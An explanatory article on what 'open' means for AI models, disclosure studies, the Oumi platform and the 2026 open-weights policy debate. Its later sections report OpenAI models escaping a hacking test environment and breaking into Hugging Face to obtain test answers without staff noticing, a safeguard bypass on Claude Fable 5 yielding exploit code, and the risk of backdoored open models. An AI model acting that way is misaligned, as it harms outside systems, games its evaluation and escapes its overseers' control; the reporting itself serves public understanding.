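# Fully open platforms for building AI models, and the case for open safety tools

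## What is released when an AI model, platform or verifier is called open

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a broad range of text, code or images, that other people can adapt to many tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on closed foundation models, which anyone can use through the company's service but nobody outside the company can download or see how it made. Other developers publish some or all of what they built, and people call both kinds of release "open".

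The difference matters because people want openness for different reasons. A hospital that wants to keep patient records off other companies' servers needs only a model it can run itself. A researcher who wants to know why that model gives a wrong answer about a drug also needs the training data. A few projects therefore publish everything that went into a model, along with software for building more models and tools for checking what models write. Their supporters argue that outsiders need all of this to hold a developer to account. Other people consider downloadable models and free tools enough, and some want developers to keep the most capable models to themselves.

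### The parts of a model

The Open Source Initiative is the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) divides an AI model into three components: weights, training data and code. Researchers usually add a fourth, the checkpoints.

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its behaviour. A person who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, or pay any hosting company to do so, and the developer cannot later take the model away. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. They mostly cannot work out why the model gives a particular answer, because the weights are billions of unlabelled numbers. The Open Source Initiative says only that the weights offer "some insight".

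A researcher who has the training data can search it for a particular passage, a copyrighted book or the questions from a test on which the model later scored well. The search has to cover data from several stages of training. Pretraining, the first stage, uses most of the data, often trillions of tokens (the word fragments into which developers split text). Later stages use smaller sets of worked examples and human preferences, which shape how the finished model talks and what it refuses.

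The code consists of data code, which filters the raw text and removes duplicates, and training code, which turns the remaining text into a model. Data code is easy to overlook. Many developers say they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but readers can't tell from that which pages they kept or how they processed them.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can observe how a model changes during training instead of guessing from the final weights. In one study described by the Open Source Initiative, researchers inserted new information into the training data of OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and observed when the model memorised it and when it forgot it. Outside researchers could not have run that experiment on a model whose developer had released only the weights. Heineman (2026),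 presenting Ai2's work, lists further uses: tracing a model's behaviour back to its pretraining data, developing new architectures, and studying how fine-tuning changes a model.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, but its training data or code stay private. A fully open model is released with its weights, all or most of its training data, and the code used to build it.

### Platforms and verifiers

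Platforms and verifiers can be open, as well as models. A platform is software for preparing data and for training, testing and deploying models. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes such software in separate packages. The information page for its largest model points to one package for reinforcement learning (training by reward), another that holds the practice tasks, and a third for repeating the company's tests (NVIDIA, 2026). Oumi is a platform that combines such steps. A verifier, such as HallOumi from the makers of Oumi, is a model or program that checks another model's output, for example by comparing each claim in a summary with the source document.

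A model, platform or verifier can be open without the others being open. A company can use an open platform to train a model that it never publishes, and a newspaper can use an open verifier to check a closed chatbot's answers. A verifier may also be a model itself, as HallOumi is, with its own weights, data and code. If its developer publishes only the weights, users can run it without knowing which examples the developer used to train it to mark claims as false.

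### Two definitions, and the quarrel over data

In 2024 the Open Source Initiative adopted version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). Under this definition, an AI system is open source if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the developer must provide the parameters (the weights) and the complete source code for preparing the data and for training and running the system. The developer must also provide "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

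Data information is not the same as data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes by what the law allows:

- **Open data**, which anyone may copy and pass on. The developer must share it.
- **Public data**, which others can inspect for as long as it stays online. The developer must say where to find it.
- **Obtainable data**, which others can get, perhaps for a fee. The developer must again say where.
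- **Unshareable data**, such as medical records. The developer may keep it back but must describe it closely enough that a hospital, say, could assemble a dataset of identical structure from its own patients.

Five of the ten most-used models in one recent ranking carry a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). But OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that such a licence alone does not mean a model meets the definition of open source AI.

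Critics find the fourth class too generous because, in their view, anything short of the full data undermines reproducibility, transparency and security. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) also calls OSI's looser reading of open data "insufficient". To test whether a description would allow a skilled person to build an equivalent system, somebody would have to build one, which would take a full training run. In practice, outsiders take on trust the description of data that only the developer can examine.

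Defenders of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) answer that the law leaves little choice. All Things Open, an open-source publisher, cites the European Union, where copyright exceptions let developers train on protected text but not republish it. Requiring developers to publish training data would limit open-source AI to material that is free to share, which OSI expects to be a tiny niche. OSI also denies that training data is to a model what source code is to ordinary software. Volunteers who helped draft the definition judged that people who want to modify a model need the training and data-processing code more than the data.

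People probably don't need the original training data to modify a model, since most who adapt one fine-tune the weights and never touch the corpus. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model was trained on stolen medical files, or on the answers to the tests used to evaluate it, can't rely on the developer's statement that it wasn't. Much of the disagreement over the word "open" is about whether it should serve people who modify models or people who audit them.

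The Linux Foundation, which supports many large open-source software projects, graded releases instead of setting a single threshold. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) has three classes, each building on the one below. Class III covers the model itself. For Class II, "Open Tooling", the developer adds the full training code and the tests needed to check its claims. Class I, "Open Science", also requires a detailed research paper, checkpoints from the course of training, log files and the raw training datasets, under any licence or none. The two standards differ on raw data but share much of their material. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) records that OSI built a draft of its definition from 11 of the Framework's 17 components.

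Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has adopted Class I as its standard. In HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the institute's director, James Landay, calls a model released with only its weights "open distribution". However, the article allows "a thoroughly documented, auditable account" of the training data instead of the data itself, which is closer to OSI's rule than to the text of Class I.

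### Five models

Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich, one of the universities behind Apertus, use a test that lies between the two standards. They count data as open if the developer publishes all or a large share of it, and they accept lists of web addresses precise enough to rebuild most of the collection. The results for five current models follow, with details from the developers.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Training data | Training code | Class |
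|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | Anthropic (US) | Private | Private | Private | Closed |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek (China) | Public | Private | Private | Open-weight |
| OLMo 3 | Ai2 (US) | Public | Public in full | Public, with checkpoints and logs | Fully open |
| Apertus 1.5 | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (Switzerland) | Public | Public | Public | Fully open |
| Nemotron 3 | NVIDIA (US) | Public | Public in part | Public | Fully open, with a reservation |

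OLMo 3 is the clearest case of a fully open model. Ai2 (2025) released its entire pretraining collection, Dolma 3, which contains 5.9 trillion tokens. The release also includes the code, intermediate checkpoints, training logs and a technical report, according to Interconnects' release post, *Olmo 3*. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. CSCS (2026) describes it as fully open and licensed under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use.

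Nemotron 3 is harder to classify. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company promised to release the weights, the software, the recipes and "all data for which we hold redistribution rights", which means some data may remain private. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on the largest version, misleadingly says in its summary that the company is releasing "the training data". On the model's information page, NVIDIA refers more precisely to "major portions" of the fine-tuning data.

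Whether Nemotron 3 counts as open therefore depends on the definition. Zingg and colleagues list it as fully transparent, with a footnote about the missing data. It could meet OSI's definition if NVIDIA described the withheld data in enough detail and its licence gave all four freedoms, though OSI does not review individual systems. It falls short of Class I on a plain reading, because that class calls for the raw datasets.

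A complete release can also leave something hidden, because developers now generate part of their training data with other models. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA had a model from the Qwen 3 family write 5.4 million summaries of court cases. Anyone can read the summaries, but nobody outside Alibaba can examine what shaped the model that wrote them, because Alibaba has published Qwen 3's weights but not its training data.

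### How much developers disclose

Five models are too few for a survey, but Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 model releases from 17 families. They used 24 yes-or-no requirements about pretraining from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford list of things developers ought to disclose. Seven of the requirements concern how the developer acquired the data, three how it processed the data, and five what the data contains. The rest cover computing power, training methods, other models the release depends on, and overlap between the training data and the tests used for the developer's reported scores.

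| Group | Releases | Mean score (of 24) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 27 | 5.19 | 1–10 |
| Open source | 14 | 16.07 | 14–18 |
| All | 41 | 8.90 | 1–18 |

The worst open-source release outscored the best open-weight one, but Islam and Zaman warn that their method partly created this gap, because they sorted the releases by whether training code and data were available and then gave points for the same things. The results for individual items are more informative. Of the 27 open-weight developers' releases, 23 came with the size of the training data, five with an adequate explanation of how the developer obtained the data, and none with the training code. Outsiders therefore generally learn little about the training text beyond its size.

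Developers also don't tend to disclose more over time. Islam and Zaman compared each release with the previous one in the same family. Across 24 comparisons, scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek's first three releases scored 6 each, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3, ending with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Meta named its data sources and their proportions for the first Llama model but gave no equivalent breakdown for later ones. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but Ai2 gained credit on three requirements and lost it on three others, including the one on computing power used in the final training run.

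Open-source developers also left gaps. The first version of Apertus scored 15. None of the 14 open-source releases adequately broke down its data by language, and no release in either group met the requirement on overlap with tests. These are failures of documentation more than of access. A researcher can download OLMo's data and count the languages, but can't do the same with DeepSeek's. The scores are based on what developers wrote down, so they understate the advantage of having the data itself.

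The method has weaknesses. The chatbot GPT-5.6 made the first pass over the documents, and both authors then checked every entry. But the second reviewer worked from existing records instead of scoring afresh, so the pair could not measure how often two independent readers would agree. The sample also leaves out Nemotron 3. The boundary between the groups is open to dispute too. OSI's volunteers thought in 2024 that Falcon, a model family from Abu Dhabi, would probably meet the definition if its licence changed. Islam and Zaman put Falcon with the open-weight models, as do Zingg and colleagues, who note that its developer released only part of the data.

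When a company announces an open model in 2026, it nearly always means only that the weights are open. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Models whose developers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe OSI asks for.

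### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on an index that combines many tests. As of 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and trailed by 177 days.

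Such figures go out of date quickly. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model. Raschka also counts only models that the public could use, so the lag behind companies' private models may be greater.

Three months is best read as the low end, because the measured lag of open-weight models depends on the choice of test as much as on the date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its own general index in May 2026. The gap is wider for cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) reported a lag of six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older models and found a lag of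 four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). An earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models*, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions stay private. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can prepare for a public test, or train on its questions by accident.

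These figures are all for open-weight models. The fully open models in the table above perform worse. In June 2026 NVIDIA published its own comparison of Nemotron 3 Ultra with rival open models. Kimi K2.6, a forerunner of K3.1 Pro, beat it on most of the tests, including one of command-line work, by 67.2 to 56.4. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, told CSCS that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

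## The case for opening everything, and the Oumi platform

Fully open models score below the best closed ones, so their supporters mostly make arguments that don't depend on performance. They say people can't trust a model unless somebody can study it, which takes the data and the code as well as the weights. They also say that science advances when researchers examine each other's work in detail, and that relying on a few companies for AI is risky in itself.

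James Landay of Stanford HAI and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) both made this case in late summer 2026, during an American debate over whether to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies had signed an open letter warning Washington against "premature restrictions". Landay and OSI agreed with the companies but thought they were asking for too little.

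### Trust needs study, and study needs data and code

The Open Source Initiative bases this premise on the four freedoms in its definition. It argues that open weights limit people's freedom to modify a model and don't let them study it fully enough to know whether to believe its answers.

Landay told Stanford HAI that without a full release, outsiders can't study how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different populations. He said they also can't test new architectures (designs for the network) at the scale where new behaviour appears.

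Some of these examples depend on the data more than others. Nobody can trace a model's cultural assumptions to its training text without having the text. But an auditor can learn a good deal about fairness by asking a closed model the same questions about different groups of people and comparing the answers, though the data would help explain any differences. Testing a new architecture at full scale also takes a great deal of computing power, which developers can't supply by publishing files. The premise is therefore strongest for questions about why a model behaves as it does, and weaker for questions about how it behaves.

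Hardly any users will ever search trillions of tokens, so they would be trusting other people to have looked, much as patients trust a drug because regulators and rival scientists could have found a problem with it. Publishing the data makes that kind of trust possible, but someone competent still has to examine it.

### Science builds on work that others can take apart

Landay credits published research with nearly every major advance in the design of AI models. He gives three examples: the transformer, the basic design of today's language models; attention, which lets a model weigh the parts of its input against each other; and mixture-of-experts routing, which sends each piece of text through only part of the network. Because these ideas were published, other researchers could question them and build on them. Landay argues that if the leading work is no longer published, the next generation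 can only tinker with what a few companies choose to disclose.

The history supports publishing methods, but not full openness. Researchers took up the transformer because its inventors described it in a paper, and a company can publish such a paper while keeping its training data private. Even this narrower argument is a serious complaint against most open-weight developers, since none of the 27 open-weight releases that Islam and Zaman checked came with its training code. To extend the argument to data, Landay has to rely on the need to reproduce and challenge results, because two laboratories that train the same design on different text can't easily tell whether the design or the text caused a difference.

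### Dependence on a few companies, and the Fable 5 order

When a few firms control the best models, they decide who gets access, at what price, and whose values are built in. Landay expects these firms to follow what the writer Cory Doctorow calls "enshittification", in which a platform first serves its users well and later exploits them. Leaving a chatbot gets harder over time because the company accumulates more of each user's history. Stanford HAI reports that Landay also worries that closed models can fail or be breached in ways outsiders can't detect, and that everybody who relies on them shares the same blind spots. He doesn't call closed models less safe from day to day.

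Landay's example is Anthropic, which took its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline in June 2026 under a US export-control order. He sees this as a preview of how access to closed AI could become a bargaining chip in disputes over trade or export controls.

The episode happened, but the US government's order did not bar Americans from the models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while only a small group of cyber-defence partners could use Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off everybody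 because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models remained available.

By Anthropic's account, the trigger was a security concern, not a trade dispute. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that weaker models could do the same. In its own tests, all eight other models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, produced the same exploit demonstration.

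The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, about five weeks before Stanford HAI published Landay's remarks.

The outage lasted less than three weeks, and customers could fall back on older Claude models. It still shows how dependent they were. Companies around the world lost a product in one evening because of a dispute they had no part in, and Anthropic itself had no warning.

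However, a customer who wants protection from such an order needs only a copy of the weights. A government can make it illegal to use a model that a company runs on its own machines, but it can't switch the model off remotely. A firm that had built its product on DeepSeek V4 would have had this protection without seeing DeepSeek's training data. The example therefore supports open weights more than it supports opening everything.

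Landay doesn't mention that running Fable 5 itself let Anthropic respond to the Amazon report by adding a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If people had been running downloaded copies of the model, nobody could have forced them to install the update.

Landay's own remedies also differ in how much openness they require. He wants AI that people can run themselves, personal data that they can carry from one service to another, and agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf) whose builders, loyalties and actions outsiders can verify. People can run a model themselves if they have its weights. Moving data between services depends on the services' rules and file formats, so a company could allow it while keeping its models closed. Only the demand to verify an agent's loyalties gives a strong reason to ask for training data and code, because a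 developer could have trained the agent to have a preference that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

### "AI needs its Linux"

The founders of Oumi make a more optimistic argument. Manos Koukoumidis, the chief executive, led work on large language models at Google Cloud, and his co-founder Oussama Elachqar was a machine-learning engineer at Apple. They expect open development to produce better AI that is also easier to inspect. They take Linux as their example, a free operating system that programmers at many rival companies maintain together and that runs much of the internet.

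In AIwire's *AI Needs Its Linux* (2025), the founders say that even the largest laboratories have only a few thousand researchers, who work in silos and repeat what others have done. Elachqar found this even at Apple, despite its almost unlimited resources. Koukoumidis recalls Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, telling him that students struggled to assemble all the software they needed, even for small experiments. The founders argue that if tens of thousands of researchers shared one set of tools, they could build on each other's results and eventually overtake the closed laboratories.

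This conclusion also depends on the premise that AI lacks organised talent more than computing power. Koukoumidis drew that lesson from DeepSeek, whose cheaply trained model had shocked the industry in the week Oumi launched. He said he wanted to help the community build "the next, truly open DeepSeek", according to SiliconANGLE's *Startup backed by top universities* (2025).

Nearly two years later, the prediction has not come true. Closed models still lead, though only by a few months, and the models closest behind them come from single companies such as Moonshot, which keep their data private. Oumi's software news log, which runs from April 2025 to August 2026, lists new features, a data curation competition and the verifier HallOumi, but no large general model built by the community.

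The comparison with Linux works better for Oumi's software than for AI models. O'Reilly's *Why Open Source Matters for AI* gives a similar example from the early web. Two companies, one of them Netscape, raced to add every feature to their web servers, while the open-source Apache server stayed simple and let anyone add extensions. Within a few years Apache was by far the most popular. A platform for building models can grow the same way, because one programmer can add support for a new training method and everyone else can use it right away. A model is harder for many people to improve together, because rebuilding it from its sources takes a full training run.

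### What Oumi built

Oumi launched on 29 January 2025, in partnership with researchers at 13 universities. Oumi (2025) announced $10 million in seed funding (a start-up's first large round of investment), led by the venture capital firms Venrock and Obvious Ventures. Oumi is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to balance profit against a stated social purpose. The founders told AIwire that a non-profit would have struggled to raise enough money and that an ordinary company would not have reflected their mission. They also thought businesses have more confidence in software with commercial support.

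They planned to earn money as Red Hat did, by giving away the core technology and selling products and services to companies that use it. Investors therefore knew from the start that a paid product would follow.

The free software covers the whole process of building a model. A user begins with the data. Oumi can have one language model write training examples and another judge them, so that the user keeps only the good ones. The user then picks a model and a training method. These are the main methods for adapting an existing model:

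- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate worked examples.
- LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, which takes much less memory. QLoRA saves more memory by also compressing the original weights.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and makes the model more likely to give the better one.
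- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Oumi added in June 2025, has the model try each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

Next, the user tests the model on standard benchmarks or uses another model to judge its outputs. Finally, the user deploys it on their own machines or with a hosting company.

Each step follows a recipe, a short text file that specifies the model, the data and the settings. A beginner can train SmolLM, a tiny model with 135 million parameters, with one command that points to a ready-made recipe. There are other recipes for testing the model and chatting with it, and another command sends the training job to Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Oumi also hopes recipes will make research repeatable. A scientist can publish the file with a paper, and anybody with the same data and enough computing power can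 run the experiment again.

Oumi says the software can train models from 10 million to 405 billion parameters. The upper figure matches the largest Llama model of 2024, but the biggest open-weight models are now larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many. Oumi's list of recipes includes a way to run the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 through another company's service, but no way to train it.

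### How open "unconditionally open" is

At its launch, Oumi called itself the first "unconditionally open" AI platform and criticised companies that pass off open-weight models as open source. It promised open code, data and weights. In the same announcement, Oumi advertised support for Llama, Qwen and Phi, whose developers keep their training data private, and for the closed services of OpenAI and Anthropic.

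*Everything you need to build state-of-the-art foundation models, end-to-end*, Oumi's description of its current software package, defines an open model as one with fully open weights, training code and data, and a permissive licence. Of the 47 entries in its tables of supported models, 12 get a tick for meeting this definition, including OLMo 3 and SmolLM. Every listed version of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma gets a cross.

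The label "unconditionally open" is accurate for the software but misleading for most of the models people train with it. Oumi publishes the code under Apache 2.0, so anyone may download it, change it, sell products based on it, and keep those products private. They may also use it with models that Oumi itself doesn't consider open. A platform limited to fully open models would have fit the label better, but it would have excluded nearly all the strongest models available for download.

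### The paid platform

In January 2025 Oumi had no version hosted on its own servers, but by October it was preparing one. In *Hours, Not Months*, Koukoumidis (2025) promised businesses custom models in hours and added that they could still do the work themselves with the free software. The paid platform opened on 31 March 2026. A customer describes a task in plain English, and an automated agent chooses the tests, generates data, trains a model, looks for weaknesses and repeats the cycle. Oumi claims this is up to 100 times faster than the usual process, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oumi aims to simplify and automate custom AI model development* (2026).

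Oumi's customers now pay for a plan and for what they use. The plans are a free trial, Pro at $25 a month, and Enterprise at a negotiated price. Fine-tuning a model of up to 16 billion parameters costs $0.49 per million tokens, so three passes through a dataset of 10 million tokens would cost $14.70, before any charges for the agent, data generation or testing.

Oumi has kept developing the free package alongside the paid platform. It released version 0.9 in September 2026, still under Apache 2.0. During the year it also added support for newer Qwen and Gemma models and for training models to use tools. The free package was ahead in some respects. EconoTimes' *Oumi Adds Agent Training Tools While Letting Companies Keep Existing Systems* (2026) reported in November that the paid platform had just added DPO, which the free package had offered since launch.

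| | Free package | Paid platform |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | January 2025 | March 2026 |
| Terms | Apache 2.0 | Subscription plus usage |
| DPO | Since launch | Since November 2026 |
| GRPO | Since June 2025 | Private preview in November 2026 |
| Oumi's automated agent | Not among the listed features | Included, "patent pending" |

The agent is the main thing paying customers get that users of the free package don't. Oumi is therefore doing a little more than supporting free software, because it is selling a separate product that it hopes to patent. But it has not moved existing features behind a paywall, as some open-source companies have, and customers who dislike the paid platform can still build models without it.

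The company's message has changed more than its licence. In 2025 Elachqar wanted to make AI "the ultimate team sport". In August 2026, when Oumi launched what it calls the Compounding AI Factory, Koukoumidis told businesses that the era of renting the best AI was ending and that they should own theirs, according to PYMNTS's *Oumi Want Every Enterprise to Build Its Own AI Brain* (2026). Both messages are about independence from a few large companies, but Oumi first asked researchers to share their work and later offered each business an advantage over its rivals.

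Oumi tells customers they will own the weights, data and recipes and can run them anywhere, but its cheaper plans limit downloads of the weights. The price list includes one download a month on the Pro plan and lists none for the free trial. A customer who can't download the weights depends on Oumi's servers much as a Claude user depends on Anthropic's.

### Whether models built on Oumi are open

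A model built on an open platform can still be closed. How open it is depends on what went into it and what its builder publishes, and Oumi's licence doesn't control either.

If a university group fine-tunes OLMo 3 on public data and publishes the new weights, the data and the recipe under a permissive licence, the result is a fully open model. With Qwen3 as the starting point, outsiders would get a complete record of the fine-tuning but none of the pretraining, which gave the model most of its knowledge. That model would not meet Oumi's own definition of fully open, even though the group had been as open as it could be.

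Paying customers usually publish nothing. DMG, an intermediary between building contractors and project managers, used Oumi to train a small Qwen3 model to check contractors' invoices. Webb (2026) reports in *Oumi can now host your Custom AI Models with a single click* that the model scored 99% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 93% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. DMG now has a cheap model that it controls, but a contractor whose invoice the model rejects can't inspect it any more than they could inspect GPT-5.2.

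Licences can also restrict a model whose builder has published nearly everything. Oumi trained HallOumi on its own platform, published the weights and the datasets, and calls the model "truly open source". But its licence forbids commercial use because of the terms on one of the datasets. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires that users be free to use a system for any purpose, so HallOumi doesn't qualify.

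Closed services also make the work harder to repeat. A recipe that used Fable 5 to write training examples would have stopped working on the evening of 12 June. Even when a service stays online, its owner can change the model behind it, and the same recipe will then produce different data. Koukoumidis warns businesses that closed services "change silently". A builder can reduce the problem by publishing the generated examples along with the recipe.

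Oumi makes openness easier for people who already want it. The recipe exists as a file from the first day of a project, so a researcher can share it without reconstructing months of work. A bank that trains a fraud detector on its customers' transactions has the same file, but it can't lawfully publish the transactions, and fraudsters could use the released weights to learn how to evade the detector.

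## Two cases for releasing less: open weights and tools only, or limits on the most capable models

Most companies that campaign for open models don't ask anyone to publish training data. In July 2026, they argued to the US government that defenders of computer systems need AI they can run and adapt themselves, which requires only weights and tools. Others who also fear cyberattacks think the most capable models may help attackers so much that developers should keep the weights private, at least at first. Both groups saw a break-in that month at Hugging Face, the website for sharing models, as support for their position.

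### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems and moved through them over a weekend with no human directing it. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials (the passwords and keys that the company's services use). Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

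To find out exactly what the agent had done, the security team had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first gave the log to leading closed models through their owners' paid services. Because the log was full of real attack commands, the services' guardrails (filters or classifiers that block or flag harmful requests) blocked the analysis as if an attacker had asked for it. Hugging Face did not name the models at the time, but its later technical report identified them as Claude Opus and Claude Fable, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

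The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, so neither the attack data nor the credentials in the log had to leave Hugging Face's systems. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its own models had broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test of how well they could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse for the test, and they got out of the test environment. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's staff had not directed any of this and did not notice it for several days. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The prototype was the main driver of the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging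 Face breach* (2026).

This case is a very strong example for supporters of open weights, because the attackers were closed models and the victim got help from a model that anyone could download.

Some retellings go further than Hugging Face did. Perrigo wrote that the company could detect the intrusion only by using the Chinese model. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says the defenders could analyse the attack and fix the problem only because they had open models. Hugging Face said that a monitoring system that uses language models to sort alerts had flagged the break-in before the team brought in GLM-5.2 to analyse the log. The company added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other firms to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack.

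The incident is good evidence that defenders benefit from having their own model, but weaker evidence that nothing else would have worked. OpenAI afterwards added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. If Hugging Face had already belonged to such a programme, a closed model might have analysed the log instead of refusing. Hugging Face would still have had to send live credentials to an outsider, however, and a small firm that discovers a break-in may not have applied beforehand.

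### The case for open weights and tools

The open letter appeared on 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face's announcement. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the letter to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that nearly matched the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Perrigo gives more weight to the break-in and to the companies' fear that Washington would restrict open models to prevent similar attacks.

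Fortune (2026) counted 25 companies behind the letter at its launch. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Oumi.

Much of the letter, published in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is about economics. The signatories say that start-ups and universities can build on a downloaded model without training one from scratch, and save expensive closed models for the problems that need them. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. When many firms adapt and host the same models, they also compete on price.

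The security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. A hosted model may refuse the work, as Hugging Face found, or go offline, as Fable 5 did in June. A defender who has the weights avoids both problems.

Defenders who have a model's weights can also adapt it. The security company CrowdStrike is fine-tuning Nemotron Nano, one of NVIDIA's smaller models, to write the queries that investigators use to search security logs. In CrowdStrike's internal tests, the model got 96% of the queries right, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

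None of this requires a developer to publish its training data. Hugging Face could sort through a log without knowing which web pages Z.ai had collected. The signatories ask the government to invest in shared datasets, evaluation tools and computing power for researchers, but they don't ask developers to release their own training data, which would expose some of them to lawsuits. A signatory can still want more than the letter asks for. Oumi signed it, as did Mozilla, which had complained that open releases come without a data recipe.

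The signatories also share Landay's worry that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The OpenAI incident partly supports this. The prototype broke into another company even though its weights were private, and Hugging Face had no way to know that OpenAI was running such a test.

The campaign's other main claim is that much of AI security has little to do with weights. An agent consists of a model, guardrails and a harness, which is the software that lets the model use tools and take actions. If a harness stops an agent from opening a company's payroll files, the restriction works regardless of what the model learned in training. People can read and test a harness like any other program. This is probably the best reason to think that open tools can do a lot of good without open training data.

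The argument is weaker where the signatories compare open weights to open-source software. The Linux Foundation says that open-source software gained acceptance by being "observable", so anyone could find and fix flaws. Open weights do help researchers, who can run experiments that a model's owner would not allow through a paid service. But programmers found flaws in software by reading its source code, and nobody can read weights in the same way.

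This matters especially for security. Hugging Face trusted GLM-5.2 with the record of a serious break-in. A developer could plant a backdoor in such a model, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, and train it to overlook certain attacks. There is no evidence that Z.ai did so. Supporters of open weights would answer that users can test a model and retrain it. Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, has published an evaluation of the security risks in products derived from open models, and NVIDIA says the results show that further training can reduce those risks. But behavioural tests can miss a backdoor if they don't include the trigger.

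### What the Open Secure AI Alliance has released

On 27 July, three days after the letter, NVIDIA and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share tools for defending software and AI agents. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* presents the Hugging Face incident as proof that defenders need open systems, though the company also says that defenders need closed models and that people can misuse open ones. The alliance had more than 120 members by 4 August, when NVIDIA listed their contributions. These are some of them:

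| Tool | Contributor | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NOOA | NVIDIA | Makes an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace and audit |
| OpenShell | NVIDIA | Restricts what an agent can see and do |
| VulnHunter | Capital One | Checks the security of code |
| Antares | Cisco | Two small models that locate known flaws in a program's code |
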